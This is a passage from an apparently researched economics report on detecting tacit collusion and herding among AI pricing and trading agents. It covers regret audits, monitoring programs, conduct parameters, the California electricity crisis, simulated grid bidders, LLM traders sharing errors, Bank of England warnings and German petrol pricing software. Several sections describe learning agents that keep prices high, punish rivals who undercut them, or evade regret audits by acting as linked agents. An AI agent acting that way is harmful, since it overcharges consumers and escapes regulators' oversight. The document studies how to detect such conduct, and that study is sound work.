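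Firms retrain their agents, so an audit of a frozen copy can quickly become out of date. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained sellers with new partners, the amount by which prices exceeded the non-collusive level fell by 80%. A strategy graph made before one firm retrained its agent could therefore show collusion that no longer existed, and the agents might learn to collude again after the audit. The regulator would have to repeat the audit after every important update.

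The regret test avoids part of this problem because it is applied to the seller's record, whichever version of the software produced it. But an agent that sets a price every second and retrains every night makes only 86,400 choices per version. Even the easier case in the earlier table needs 128 million rounds, or nearly 1,500 versions. Averaging over such a long record could hide a short period of collusion. If a seller had a regret of 20 in a tenth of the rounds and none in the rest, its overall regret would be at most 2.

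The 2025 paper describes an alternative, proposed by Chassang and Ortner, that would control the agent continuously. Firms would have to attach a monitoring program to their pricing algorithm so that the two together satisfy a no-regret condition. A firm could then retrain its agent without removing the monitor.

Firms also have good reason to keep their algorithms secret. The regret test requires prices, sales and the probability of each price, but not the code. If the software changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from the prices. But an auditor who queries an agent and learns what it would charge in all 225 situations has in effect a copy of its pricing policy, so a regulator would need to protect those answers as carefully as source code.

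This protection does not help if the evidence of collusion lies in the relationship between agents. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that linked agents can profit at others' expense while each agent's record looks competitive, and that regret audits can also miss this. They propose that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market actually has.

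## Can the non-collusive price be calculated?

Calvano and colleagues could calculate the non-collusive price because they had chosen the costs and the demand curve. Hartline and colleagues designed their audit so that a regulator would not need that price. Economists studying real markets have tried to calculate it, either by measuring costs directly or by observing how prices react when costs or demand change by a known amount.

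### What a known change reveals

In the two-seller market, a price of 55 fits both a cartel with a unit cost of 10 and non-colluding sellers with a unit cost of 32.5. The two explanations predict different reactions to a change:

| | Price without collusion | Price in a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55 | 55 |
| Unit cost rises by 6 | 59 | 58 |
| Demand intercept rises by 6 | 57 | 58 |

The conduct parameter θ is the reaction to demand divided by the reaction to cost. It is 2/4 = ½ for the non-colluding sellers and 3/3 = 1 for the cartel. An investigator who knows that a new tax added 6 to each seller's costs does not need to know the original costs.

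This works only if unit costs do not depend on output. In the earlier example, the non-colluding sellers whose costs rise with output would raise their price by 3 after either change, as the cartel would.

Bresnahan's solution was to use a change in the slope of demand. Suppose a substitute product makes buyers more sensitive to price, and demand changes from P = 100 − Q to P = 77.5 − 0.5Q. The new curve still gives a price of 55 at 45 units, so perfectly competitive sellers would keep charging 55. The non-colluding sellers with rising costs would cut their price to 50.50, and the cartel would cut its to 43.75.

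In 2014 Steven Berry and Philip Haile extended this reasoning to markets where sellers offer different products and demand need not follow a straight line. The investigator needs something that changes how far a seller can profitably raise its price above cost without changing that cost. A rise in one rival's costs, a new competitor or a change in the mix of buyers can do this. A rise in fuel prices that affects every seller would not work, because it also raises the seller's own cost. The investigator also needs prices and quantities from many markets or periods.

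Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson used this idea in 2021 to test how American cereal makers compete. In outline, their method is:

1. Estimate demand.
2. For each theory of how firms behave, calculate the markup it predicts and subtract it from the price. What remains is the cost that the theory implies.
3. Check whether the implied cost moves with something that cannot affect the true cost. If it does, the theory is probably wrong.

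Suppose the demand intercept rises by 6 and the two sellers' price goes from 55 to 57. If they were a cartel, their unit cost would have had to fall from 10 to 8 at the same moment, for no reason. It is more believable that they were not colluding, which would mean their cost stayed at 32.5. In the cereal market, the data fitted ordinary profit maximisation better than the theory that firms with the same large shareholders compete less hard.

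A wrong demand model can reverse the conclusion. The figures above assume a straight demand curve, on which a cartel passes on less of a cost increase than non-colluding sellers do. If a 1% price rise instead always cut sales by about 2%, two non-colluding sellers would charge a third more than their cost, and a cartel would charge double. A cost increase of 6 would then raise the price by 8 without collusion and by 12 in a cartel, so the larger price increase would point to the cartel. The oil models similarly depended on assumed elasticities.

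Partial collusion can also pass the test. Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 10 always keep their price 5 above the non-collusive level. Their price is 45, and it reacts to changes in cost and demand exactly as a non-collusive price would. The investigator would conclude that they were competing with a unit cost of 17.5. Kenneth Corts described this weakness in 1999. In this example, the investigator can avoid the mistake only by knowing the sellers' actual costs.

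### The cost of a megawatt-hour

Wholesale electricity is one of the few markets where outsiders can know sellers' costs well. Fuel makes up most of the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh) at a gas-fired plant, and American regulators recorded how much fuel each plant burned when the utilities were still monopolies. Electricity is also very expensive to store, so sellers cannot hold much of it back to sell later at a higher price.

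California opened its wholesale market to competition in 1998, and its utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to private firms. In 2000 prices soared, while the utilities still had to sell to households at fixed rates. One of them went bankrupt. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, calculated what a perfectly competitive market would have charged in each hour from June 1998 to October 2000:

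1. Rank the fossil-fuel plants by running cost, which consists of fuel, maintenance and, in part of southern California, pollution permits.
2. Start with the electricity the state needed that hour, including some reserve. Subtract imports and the output of nuclear, hydroelectric, geothermal, wind and solar plants. The fossil-fuel plants must supply the rest.
3. Take plants out of service at random, according to how often each type breaks down, and find the running cost of the most expensive plant still needed. Repeat this 100 times and average the results.

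A lower price would also have attracted fewer imports, so the researchers used importers' own bids to estimate how many fewer.

Buyers paid $8.98 billion between June and October 2000, up from $2.04 billion in the same months of 1999. Fundamentals explain a good part of the increase, because even in a perfectly competitive market buyers would have paid $4.53 billion in 2000, up from $1.66 billion in 1999. The remaining $4.45 billion, about half of what they paid in 2000, came from prices above the competitive level.

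The estimates look reasonable in quiet periods. From December to April, when demand was low and winter rain was filling the reservoirs, the amount paid above the estimated competitive price was less than 2% of the total bill. If the calculation had left out some large, constant cost, a large gap should have appeared in those months too.

The researchers also found that sellers had not become much more aggressive in 2000. In August and September, average imports fell to 3,627 megawatts from 6,764 a year earlier, and the demand left for California's fossil-fuel plants rose from 5,690 megawatts to 10,007. Markups at any given level of that demand were similar to those of earlier years, but demand was at high-markup levels for far more hours.

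### Scarcity, or errors in the benchmark

Scott Harvey and William Hogan disputed estimates of this kind in several papers, including *Market Power and Market Simulations* (2002). Guthrie and Videbeck, in *Approaches to Assessing Market Power in Electricity Markets*, quote them as writing that "the error is larger than the effect being estimated". Much of the argument concerned a separate benchmark by Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn, who replied in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001). According to Joskow and Kahn, Harvey and Hogan argued that an owner may have innocent reasons to leave a plant idle when the price exceeds its fuel cost. Starting a plant costs money, owners must often decide hours ahead whether to run it without knowing demand, and plants break down.

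A Cato Institute article adds that nobody would build the most expensive plant if prices never rose above its running cost, because it could not recover its construction costs. This is a good reason not to treat every price above running cost as misconduct. But in a competitive market, scarcity raises the price above running cost only when the available plants are already producing all they can, and California's often were not. *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (Puller, 2007) examined the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. each day and found that the large private firms nearly always had unused capacity in plants that were already running. In about 22% of cases, a firm left such capacity unused even though the price was more than $30 above the cost of using it.

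Start-up costs are also too small to explain the gap. Borenstein and colleagues put them at about $39 million over the whole period, compared with $5.55 billion in payments above the competitive level. Harvey and Hogan found a plant that ran at a loss on 17 June 2000, but Joskow and Kahn report that this was the only such case out of 660 in their sample for that month.

Breakdowns are harder to rule out, because plant owners report their own. Joskow and Kahn accept that they cannot prove any particular plant was idle on purpose. Their best evidence is a comparison with Duke Energy, which had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance and so had little to gain from a higher price. Duke produced proportionally more than its rivals in southern California and reported far fewer breakdowns. This is only one firm, and Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy power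 at these prices, funded the work. Still, it is difficult to see why a firm with little to gain from a higher price would have had so many fewer genuine breakdowns.

Comparing the competing benchmarks gives some idea of the possible error. All figures are in dollars per MWh for 2000:

| Month | Market price | Borenstein and colleagues | Joskow and Kahn, first estimate | Joskow and Kahn, revised |
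|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 120 | 54 | 63 | 77 |
| July | 106 | 59 | 68 | 60 |
| August | 166 | 76 | 122 | 81 |
| September | 115 | 77 | 104 | 83 |

Joskow and Kahn's two estimates for August differ by $41, a large change to come from better data and assumptions. But every benchmark in the table is below the market price. This agreement is weaker evidence because the teams used such similar methods.

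Borenstein and colleagues report a standard error of $1.19 billion on their $5.55 billion estimate, but it covers only random plant breakdowns, not mistaken assumptions. For June 1998 their method gives a competitive price of $22.55, when the actual price was $12.09. They attribute this to special contracts that paid some plants to run regardless of the market price. An error of $10 would be far larger than the gap of less than $2 they found between actual and competitive prices for August 1999, but it would barely affect the $90 gap for August 2000. Harvey and Hogan's objection is therefore convincing for the quieter months but not for the summer of 2000.

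The non-collusive price is harder to calculate in places that depend on hydroelectric power. Running water through a turbine costs almost nothing, but the same water could earn more next month, so the cost of using it now depends on expected future prices. Borenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the dams' actual output as given. Guthrie and Videbeck consider simulations of the non-collusive price particularly unsuitable for New Zealand, where hydropower dominates.

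### High prices without a cartel

None of this shows that the Californian firms colluded. Borenstein and colleagues compared actual prices with those expected under perfect competition. In the two-seller market, the perfectly competitive price would be 10, but the non-collusive price is 40 because each seller holds back some output for its own benefit. A firm that owns several power plants can likewise gain by idling one and earning more from the others, whatever its rivals do.

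Puller calculated the missing benchmark. Five private firms owned most of the fossil-fuel capacity. Puller first used gas prices and the weather in neighbouring states to estimate how much the other suppliers would sell at each price. The five firms shared the remaining demand. Puller then calculated the price under perfect competition, Cournot competition and a perfect cartel.

Actual prices were on average $16.22 above the perfectly competitive level, $3.28 above the Cournot level and $52.03 below the cartel level. About four-fifths of the markup over the competitive price therefore required no collusion, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance.

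On Puller's scale, the conduct parameter is 0 for perfect competition, 1 for Cournot competition and 5 for a perfect cartel of five firms. The estimate was 0.97 for the whole period up to November 2000, but 1.54 for the last six months of that period. Two of the five firms had estimates significantly above 1 in those months. One was Dynegy, whose estimate was probably too high because Puller's data on its output were incomplete.

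The estimates could also be too low, because Puller had no data on output sold in advance. A firm that had secretly sold most of its output this way had less reason to withhold output, so the same restraint would be more suspicious. Puller warns that using the method to decide antitrust cases would be "problematic", because the results for 2000 fit several kinds of behaviour.

Later research has not fully settled the matter. Orea and Steinbuks (2012) allowed conduct to differ between firms and over time. They found that it did, but that it was closer to Cournot competition than to collusion. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, a paper from the consultancy The Brattle Group, instead presents evidence that suppliers coordinated in 2000. Even with unusually good cost data, then, economists can more easily show that prices were too high for perfect competition than explain why they were.

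### Learning agents on a crowded grid

An electricity market can have more than one non-collusive price even when every cost is known, because it can have several one-period Nash equilibria. Finding them all soon becomes impractical as the grid grows, so in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for collusion without calculating the equilibria.

Their August 2026 study simulated four power producers at different points on a small grid. Each producer's agent learned how steeply to raise its asking price as it sold more. It received data on its own sales and profit and the price at every point on the grid, but not on the other agents' bids. The researchers trained the agents in 18 versions of the market, which combined three levels of demand, three sizes of cost difference, and power lines with or without limits on how much they could carry.

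Without line limits, prices were generally only modestly higher than if everyone had bid their true cost, but they were much higher with limits, especially when demand was high. A full line can give a producer power over the price without help from its rivals. If a town needs 100 megawatts and its line can bring in only 70, the town must buy the other 30 from the local plant at almost any price.

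The researchers picked three of the markets with line limits and applied three tests:

- **Punishment.** They ran a forced-deviation test, in which one agent had to bid for the highest immediate profit.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the agents with little memory and little concern for future profit. If the agents had been colluding, prices and profits should fall.
- **Repeated best responses.** Starting from the learned bids, they let each agent in turn switch to its most profitable immediate bid, again and again. Collusion predicts that the first switches pay off but that profits then fall below their original level.

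| Market | Punishment | Short-sighted agents | Repeated best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Clear | Bids stayed high, punishment disappeared | Early gains, then generally lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | From two of the three rivals | Bids stayed high, punishment disappeared | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | None | Bids hardly changed | No such pattern |

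Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the first two markets are consistent with tacit collusion and that the high prices in the third more plausibly come from the crowded grid. An investigator with only the price data would have seen high prices in all three.

The evidence for the first two is weaker than the three passed tests suggest. Making the agents short-sighted was supposed to lower prices but did not. The researchers still count this test as support because the punishment disappeared, but agents can hardly punish a deviation they barely remember. Bids stayed high, which suggests that some of the profit in these markets also came from the grid. The researchers also did not compare the rivals' lower bids with the rivals' most profitable ordinary replies, so some of the apparent punishment may be competition. The repeated best responses are better evidence, since they show that the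 agents were passing up immediate gains that would have led to lower profits later.

### Markets where an auditor can find the value

Financial markets most resemble electricity markets when an auditor can soon find out what an asset was worth. The payoff of an option that expires today will be known tonight. An exchange-traded fund holds a published basket of shares, so its value can be calculated from their prices. Market makers in heavily traded shares also have fairly measurable costs, mainly fees, equipment and the risk of holding stock for a few seconds.

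Like oil, most company shares, long-dated bonds and currencies can be kept and sold later, so the cost of selling one today is whatever it might fetch later. Two honest investigators with different forecasts of that later price would therefore calculate different non-collusive prices. A contract for next summer's electricity has the same problem, even though electricity itself is hard to store.

Even for an option that expires today, an auditor needs to know how much each order moves the price and what else the trader holds. A trader with a large private swap may have reasons, not visible in its exchange records, to trade less or to push the price. Puller lacked similar data on electricity sold in advance.

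Several known changes could take the place of a fuel tax or a new rival:

| Change | What it shifts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new exchange fee or transaction tax | The cost of trading | It may affect every trader at once |
| An index fund's scheduled purchases | Demand | Others may trade ahead of them |
| A technical failure at one market maker | The number of competitors | The failure may itself be due to market turmoil |

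In Dou and colleagues' market, when an asset is worth 1 more than average, non-colluding speculators push its price up by about 0.67, and a cartel pushes it up by 0.50. If regulators taxed speculators 0.06 for each unit they traded, the non-colluding increase would shrink by 0.04 and the cartel's by 0.03.

Noise trading can easily hide that difference. When its standard deviation is 100, it typically moves the price by 0.2 on its own. An investigator would need about 3,200 periods on each side of the tax change to distinguish the two reactions with reasonable confidence, even if every period brought equally good news. For an option that expires daily, that is almost 13 years on each side. Market makers who update their quotes many times a second could supply enough data much sooner, although quotes a fraction of a second apart are not independent observations.

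The test is harder to apply to learning agents than it was to power companies. The predictions assume that sellers adjust to the change as well as they can, but a Q-learner that has stopped exploring does not detect that the tax has raised its costs, so it would keep placing the same orders. Neither theory predicts this. The investigator would have to wait until the owner retrained the agent, and the new version might not behave like the old one. The test better suits a language model whose instructions state its costs, because it can react at once.

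## Can coordination be told from the same model reacting to the same news?

Two trading firms may run agents that use the same language model and newswire. When news breaks, both agents place similar orders at almost the same time. An investigator reading the order records might suspect collusion, although neither agent was responding to the other.

Ordinary trading software can already look coordinated when competing firms all withdraw their quotes at once in response to the same news. Aldridge describes work by Budish and colleagues in which a public signal changes an asset's value and makes every market maker's quotes out of date at the same moment. Each firm then races to replace its own quotes before a faster trader exploits them. Aquilina and colleagues found in London Stock Exchange records that these races are frequent and last microseconds.

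### Three reasons for trading alike

In a common reaction to news, each agent reads the same information correctly and does what is best for itself. In herding through shared errors, agents make the same mistake because they share a model, data feed or risk formula. In mutual restraint, which is tacit collusion, each agent trades less than would earn it the most at that moment.

Researchers use "herding" in several senses. S. J. Lee (2026), in slides on AI and financial stability, defines it as ignoring one's private information to follow the market, and lists it separately from collusion and from reliance on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes agents that defer more to the crowd under stress, so their actions move together even if their models and data differ. Early experiments on whether AI agents herd in this way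 have given mixed results.

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Common reaction to news | Shared errors | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per agent | Falls as more agents join | Falls, and can turn into a loss | Stays above the non-collusive benchmark |
| One agent breaks away | Others adjust only if it pays at once | Little or no reaction | Others may punish it |
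| Correlation once public information is removed | Disappears | Remains | Can disappear, except during punishment |
| One firm changes its model | Correlation remains | Correlation falls if the new model makes different errors | All the agents' profits fall, at least for a while |

Over-pruning bias does not fit the table neatly, because it is a shared error that raises the agents' profits.

### Crowding lowers profits

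Agents that act on the same news compete for the same opportunity. In the market that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated, a single informed speculator would earn 125 when an asset is worth 1 more than average. Two competing speculators would earn 55.6 each. Nine would earn 5 each if they competed and 13.9 each if they formed a cartel. An investigator therefore has to compare profits with the benchmark for the same number of agents.

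Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, prove a similar result for traders too small to affect the price individually. Their paper first circulated in March 2026 as *Human Edge, Machine Limits*. The AI traders in it have no private information. Each uses Q-learning to find a rule for how much to buy at every price. They start with different rules and different settings, but they all learn from the same market prices, and on average they converge on one rule:

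order = (value estimated from the price − price) / γ,

where γ is a cost that rises with the size of the order. The researchers call this convergence algorithmic herding. As more AI traders use the rule, their combined orders move the price against them, and the profit per trader falls towards zero.

Traders this small could not gain by holding back, so the model rules out collusion by assumption. It shows what correlated trading can look like without collusion, but not whether such trading is more common than collusion. The proof also requires the AI traders' combined behaviour to have only a weak effect on how profitable each trading rule is, which becomes harder to assume as their share of the market grows.

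Meng and Chen (2026) model how quickly crowding destroys a profitable signal. Suppose a signal would lose half its value in 12 months without AI trading, and AI trading doubles the rate of decay, which cuts the half-life to 6 months. If the agents' signals became twice as correlated, the half-life would fall to 4 months under their formula.

Shared errors can be worse for the agents than crowding. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset in which language models traded alongside noise traders. When the models received a reliable estimate of the asset's value, the price followed the true value more closely as more of them took part. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors grew to five to seven times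 those in a market of noise traders alone. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

The study measures prices rather than profits, but agents that sell an underpriced asset lose money to anyone who knows its value, so rising profits count against shared error as the explanation. A shared error can also push the price away from the asset's value, while mutual restraint makes the price respond too weakly to news.

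### When one agent drops out

An outage at one firm can provide evidence that a forced-deviation test does not, because the remaining agent suddenly has the opportunity to itself.

If its rival were removed from the two-speculator market, a competing agent would raise its order by half, from 167 units to 250, while a cartel member would double its order, from 125 to 250. An agent that reacts only to the news would keep its order the same. These ratios do not depend on the asset's value or on how far each order moves the price, so the investigator needs to know less than for a profit comparison.

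The prediction can fail for a Q-learner that has stopped exploring, because the learner may react no more to an outage than to a new tax. An unchanged order would then be weak evidence of whether it had been colluding.

### Removing the common signal

An investigator can also check whether agents still trade alike once the effect of public information has been taken out. Suppose the news is good on two days and bad on two, and three agents place these orders, with minus signs for sales:

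| Day | News | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | +1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | −8 | −12 | −9 |
| 4 | −1 | −12 | −8 | −11 |

The correlation is 0.96 between A and B and 0.995 between A and C, so both pairs look closely linked. A regression of each agent's orders on the news shows that all three buy 10 units on good news and sell 10 on bad. Subtracting that response leaves the part that the news does not explain:

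| Day | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | −1 |

The correlation between A and B is now zero, but between A and C it is still 0.89. (Four days are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test.) A and C have something in common besides this news, which could be a quirk of a shared model, a second piece of news that the investigator left out, or a private arrangement.

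The zero correlation does not rule out collusion between A and B either, because correlation ignores the size of orders. If both had agreed to trade three-quarters as much, their correlations before and after controlling for the news would be the same. The restraint would appear only in the regression, as a response of 7.5 units instead of 10, and the investigator would need a benchmark to know that 10 was the competitive response.

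An investigator who treats past prices as public information and removes their effect also removes any punishment under a price-trigger strategy, since that punishment is a reaction to past prices. It is safer to first remove the effect of news from outside the market, such as company results, and to study reactions to past prices separately.

Ross and colleagues applied the method to seven language models. Each model traded in 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed each model's response to the gap and compared the remaining behaviour across all 21 pairs. It was more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance of the remaining behaviour below about half that of a single model.

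That is good evidence that different models share habits, but those habits may not be errors. The researchers removed only the response to the gap, so two models that reacted sensibly to the same analysts' views would still appear correlated. The 21 pairs also come from seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

### Changing the model

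If two agents trade alike because they use the same model, giving one of them a different model may not make their trading less similar. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than models from different companies, though seven models are too few to rule out a difference. A firm that moved to a more capable model from another supplier could even end up trading more like its rivals.

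The shared part may also lie outside the language model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents use a few language models to form views on 20 shares, and automatic rules then adjust the clients' holdings. Kohli assumed that half the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and that 30% of agents halve a client's risky holdings after a 15% loss.

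When one provider supplied about 80% of the agents, as in the consumer chatbot market, the clients' views varied only as much as those of about 2.0 independent investors. Even with perfect diversity among providers, the figure would be 3.5 investors, because different models partly agree. This similarity did not increase market-wide selling, since acting on those views mostly moved money between shares.

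The automatic rules caused the selling. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the share index by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Depending on the agents' market share, the effect was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that worked from the same views but reviewed each client about once a month. The ratio is uncertain (1.82 ± 0.79 at a 5% share) because Kohli ran each version only three times.

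Spreading Kohli's agents across more providers changed the size of the worst falls by just 0.2%. Varying the rules' settings, slowing the trades and limiting how much agents could trade at once reduced it by 63%. The agents had no strategy towards one another, so an investigator who saw them keep selling together after a change of model would be wrong to infer collusion.

Switching agents to other providers reduced the fall in the index when only one provider's model received false information. The index fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents and 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider's model received the false information, the index fell more than 1.2% however the agents were divided among providers.

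The other agents' profits are a better guide to collusion than the correlation. When one agent leaves a crowded strategy, those that remain should earn slightly more, whereas when a competing agent replaces a colluding one, the others should earn less. Profits fell this way when trained sellers met new rivals in the 2020 pricing experiment, but only temporarily. An investigator would therefore need to measure profits soon after the change and check that the market itself had not changed in the meantime.

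### A supplier as the link

A common supplier can coordinate its clients' agents as well as make them similar. If one system receives every client's information and recommends the orders that maximise their combined profit, the clients can earn cartel profits without contacting or punishing one another.

An investigator could test for this by checking whether the supplier's advice to one client changes when a rival signs up. In the two-speculator market, a supplier with one client would recommend buying 167 units. If the other speculator also signed up, a supplier that treated them separately would still recommend 167 each, while one that maximised their joint profit would recommend 125 each. Pooling the clients' data could also change the advice by improving the forecasts, so the investigator should check whether the recommended orders shrink even when the forecast is the same. Harrington's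 adoption test, described earlier, applies similar reasoning to prices.

In an experiment with 107 participants, Rebholz (2025) gave rival sellers price recommendations from an algorithm, designed either for each seller or for the group. Recommendations biased towards collusive prices influenced the participants at first. Clients would have less opportunity to ignore a supplier's advice if their software followed it automatically.

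A supplier could also coordinate its clients by accident. The Gemini sellers described earlier tended to open at the same high price, which gave them a common starting point that human rivals might have had to negotiate. Agents that share a model can therefore still collude, and finding a common supplier does not show whether they colluded or reacted alike to the same news, whatever liability the law may attach to sharing one.

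### The Bank of England's two concerns

The Bank of England has warned about both herding and collusion, usually separately. In a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that agents pursuing profit without constraints might collude or behave in destabilising ways, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024). Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* quotes Hall's separate concern about an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market". In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding among the potential risks, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

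Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee in a letter that the Bank's testing has concentrated on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, April 2026). In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that agents could worsen market stress if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which uses simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

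Breeden did not mention collusion. At the same forum, held by the European Central Bank in Sintra, Goldstein presented the experiments in which trading agents learn to trade less aggressively. He pointed out that investigators usually detect human collusion through communication or shared intent, and that AI agents may not need either to collude.

Hall returned to collusion in a speech on 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents*. Hall said that autonomous agents could engage in "collusive behaviour", make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

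The Financial Policy Committee's assessment later that month was closer to Breeden's speech. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee was concerned about many agents responding to similar information, even when each works as intended. The committee judged that the use of such agents in systemically important functions was still limited. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The article does not mention collusion.

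Herding and collusion call for different safeguards. Breeden suggested that regulators might need something like a circuit breaker to halt trading across a market when faulty AI models cause a collapse. That could stop a herd of agents from selling, but it would do nothing about agents that quietly trade too little, because their restraint may never move prices enough to trigger it.

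## Do real markets show what the simulations show?

Researchers can run a simulated market with and without a learning agent, but in a real market they have to wait for something to change, such as firms installing pricing software or dealers abandoning an old habit, and compare prices before and after. The best field studies cover German petrol, online retail, Australian batteries and, from long before AI agents, American shares. They show that automation can raise prices, but provide less evidence on whether sellers punish one another.

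### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. These reports gave Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a detailed record of prices, but not of which stations used pricing software. They inferred adoption from changes in each station's behaviour. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title:

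1. Measure four habits at each station: how often it changes its price each day, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each habit, find the week that best marks a break between old and new behaviour.
3. Label the station an adopter if at least two of these breaks fall within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this standard. The figure proves little by itself, because if a station's four breaks were scattered at random over three years, two of them would fall that close together about a quarter of the time. The dates are more convincing, because most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

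A station might also adopt software because it has a new manager or because local demand is changing, and either could affect its margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. The study therefore relied on adoption by the station's brand, estimated from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software and is unlikely to be reacting to conditions at one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

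A brand might change its pricing policy when it introduces the software, and this method would not detect that. But a new policy should also raise margins at stations with no local competitor, and adoption did not raise margins there. That suggests the software changed how stations competed, not just how well they predicted demand.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. Smaller figures from earlier versions still circulate, including those in a 2020 working paper by Assad and a 2021 version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021):

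| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise in small markets where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 | 9% | 38% |
| Published study | 15% | Almost 40% |

In the 2021 version, the 38% rise was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

An example shows why both rivals may need the software. Suppose two stations each sell 200 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €20 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it sells 300 litres and earns €24 an hour until the other matches it. Both then sell 200 litres and earn €16 an hour. Over a 16-hour day, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than eight hours to respond. Against software that responds in five minutes, the station that cuts loses about €63. A station with the software can still profit by undercutting a slower rival, but neither station gains from a cut when both have it.

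The stations' behaviour fits this account. Where all of them adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly builds in the faster response, since speed of response is one of the signs used to identify adoption, but it does not build in the difference between cuts and rises.

Matching a price cut is weaker evidence of collusion than the punishment in the 2020 pricing experiment, where sellers answered a small cut with a larger one. In the petrol example, a station that did not match would sell 100 litres an hour and earn €10 instead of €16, so matching is its most profitable reply. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the stations or the software companies.

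According to the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the software was learning to collude. It can't have learned from scratch, as the simulated sellers did, because that would have taken many years even with frequent price changes. Software companies say their products first train on past data, which could shorten the process. The delay also leaves little data on the higher margins. The 2021 version's data end in December 2018, so stations that adopted in mid-2017 contributed only about six months of them.

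### Fast and slow sellers

Prices can rise because one seller reacts faster than another, even if neither punishes anyone. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

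Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 33.3. If one is slow, it knows that the other will see its price and respond, so it has less to gain from a low price:

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
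| Slow seller chooses first | 35.7 | 33.9 | 2,232 | 2,302 |

Both firms earn more than they would under simultaneous pricing, and each is maximizing its own profit. In a cartel, each would charge 50 and earn 2,500. An investigator who used simultaneous pricing as the non-collusive benchmark would therefore measure an average profit gain (Δ) of 0.16 even though there was no collusion.

When Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers, it implied that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on their model of demand. The retailers may also differ in other ways that matter to shoppers, so the 30% price gap doesn't measure the effect of speed alone.

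Brown and MacKay also show that if every seller commits to a rule based on its rivals' prices, simple rules can support prices as high as a cartel's. They point out that such rules could explain the German result as well as collusion could. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) later found that one fast seller can force prices up by itself, even against a rival that cares only about today's profit. The German petrol market does not seem to have worked this way, since margins stayed flat where only one of the local stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

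### Price wars and resets on Amazon

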